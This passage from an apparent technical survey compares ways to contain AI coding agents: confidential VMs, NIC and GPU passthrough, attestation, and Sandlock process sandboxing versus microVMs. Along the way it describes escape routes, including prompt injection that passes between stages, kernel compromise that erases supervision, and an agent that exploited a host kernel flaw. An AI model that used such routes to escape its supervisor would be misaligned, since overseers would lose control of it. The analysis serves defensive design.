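Running the inspector at a more privileged level of the same confidential machine is safer. Veil, a system by Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, uses AMD's four privilege levels this way to protect critical services from the "huge and vulnerable" kernels that confidential machines typically run. An inspector at the highest level could watch the agent's kernel without revealing anything to the host, but the operator would have to trust the inspector's code with everything in the machine.

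### Devices and extra code

Passing a device through to a guest creates another conflict. Software on the host handles a guest's requests to a virtual network card, and PwnEscape exploited a fault in such software. Passthrough removes that software from the path by giving the guest direct control of a real card. Airlock's supervisor used a network card this way.

The operator now has to trust the card's firmware to handle whatever a hostile guest sends, and the IOMMU to stop the card from accessing other memory. Passthrough therefore moves some of the risk to a part of the system that neither seL4's proofs nor AWS's yet cover.

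Newer confidential platforms let a guest check a signed statement from a device before using it, and protect the connection between guest and device from the host. *Airlock* suggests also moving the supervisor's work onto a network card with its own processor, an approach that NVIDIA promotes for its BlueField-4 cards. The agent and the supervisor would then not share a main processor, which would remove one cause of joint failure. But the design would have to prevent the agent from bypassing the card.

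Each added layer also brings code that can be faulty. Zhou and colleagues explain that once confidential machines stopped trusting the hypervisor, they needed new security software to replace services it used to provide. AMD's part of the trusted base also includes firmware for the secure processor and updates to the main processor's internal code, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds.

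Firecracker's jailer, which had a flaw of its own in January 2026, shows that an added layer can introduce new vulnerabilities. Before adding a layer, a designer should ask what an attacker would gain by capturing it. An attacker would gain a lot from a program that starts with root privileges or holds tokens.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) raises both problems because it is a powerful device with a lot of software. Many coding agents do not need one, because the model runs elsewhere and the agent's machine reaches it over the network. An agent that trains or runs models on its own machine may need one.

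KNOX pairs its TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own enclave. The agent's control program runs in the TDX machine and the model's calculations run on the GPU, so the host should not see the weights or the prompts. Anyone checking the system has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA. They also have to confirm that the two enclaves are in the same computer, because TEE.fail showed that an attacker could present an attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own.

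Duddu and colleagues report that producing attestations adds less than 1% overhead. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and trusts any attestation signed with a manufacturer's key, so anyone who stole a key could forge attestations that would be accepted. It also does not address how well the GPU and its driver would withstand a hostile agent.

Alex Zenla, the founder of the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that GPU security is a decade behind processor virtualisation. She said that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs with full kernel privileges, and that a bug in one gives an attacker access to the host's kernel memory. Edera sells GPU isolation, so her "decade" is best treated as marketing. Her point about drivers is more convincing, because any large program with those privileges is a risk.

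The risk also depends on where the GPU driver runs. If containers share a GPU through a driver in the host's kernel, a bug in that driver can expose the whole host. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest and the same bug exposes only the guest's kernel, but the guest can then send commands directly to the GPU and its firmware. An operator can avoid some of the danger by giving each GPU to one customer at a time and clearing its memory between customers. The operator may not be able to run the supervisor in a Nitro enclave on the same machine, because several of AWS's GPU machines can't host enclaves.

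### Stronger walls or tighter permissions

Designers could put their effort into limiting what the agent may do instead of building all these barriers. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that process-level rules suit much agent code better than containers or virtual machines. Their Linux sandbox, Sandlock, is for agents on a developer's own computer and needs no administrator rights.

Part of the argument is about speed. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay before each one soon becomes noticeable. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and 44 times as long under Docker, the common container software. They put the start-up time of a Firecracker microVM at about 100 milliseconds. But an operator can start one microVM for each task and run all of the task's commands inside it, which weakens the speed argument against microVMs.

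The argument about permissions is stronger. An agent needs some network access to do its job, and an attacker can misuse a site that the agent is allowed to visit. Sandlock can therefore limit an agent to particular pages and types of request. It can also tighten the rules during a task, for example by allowing network access while the agent installs packages and removing it before the tests start.

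Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read the company's private data without network access, while another can use the network but receives only what the first passes to it. A prompt injection that hijacks either stage gets only that stage's permissions. It could still insert harmful instructions into the data that the next stage receives.

The Linux kernel enforces the rules that Sandlock can settle in advance, such as which folders the agent may read. A supervisor process decides cases that depend on details known only when the agent makes a request, such as the address behind a connection. If neither can check a request safely, Sandlock refuses it. All ten of Wang and Zheng's tests gave the intended result, but the tests checked that the rules worked as written, and none was a determined attempt to break out. Sandlock can apply rules about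 particular pages to encrypted traffic only if the agent's programs accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read it.

Other designs assume the kernel will be compromised, which could let an attacker remove all of these rules at once. *Airlock* argues that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent. Under Sandlock, the two share the host's kernel, so an agent that takes control of it can read every file, open any connection and erase the separation between stages.

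Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and accept that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile customers on shared servers. Excluding these flaws is hard to defend even on a developer's laptop, because Dinaburg's agent found and used a flaw in a host kernel within hours. A hijacked agent is as hostile as those customers, and it runs on the same machine that holds the developer's keys.

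But stronger isolation does not help when the way out is a permitted service or a faulty proxy, as in the OpenAI and Docker cases. Tightening permissions is also usually cheaper than adding a verified kernel or an enclave, so it makes sense to start by removing access to any token, file or site the agent does not need.

The task determines how tight the limits can be. KNOX lists the expected tool calls before the agent starts, which works for tasks such as fetching product reviews and emailing a summary. Wang and Zheng object that agents decide what to run as they go, so no fixed list can anticipate what they will run. They are probably right about coding agents, since nobody knows in advance which tests will fail or what the agent will need to fix them.

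An operator could also combine the two approaches by running Sandlock inside a microVM and having a supervisor outside the microVM enforce the most important rules a second time. Airlock already checks file access twice in this way. Companies that host many customers on one server need the stronger isolation sooner, because careful permissions on one customer's agent don't protect that customer from another customer's agent.
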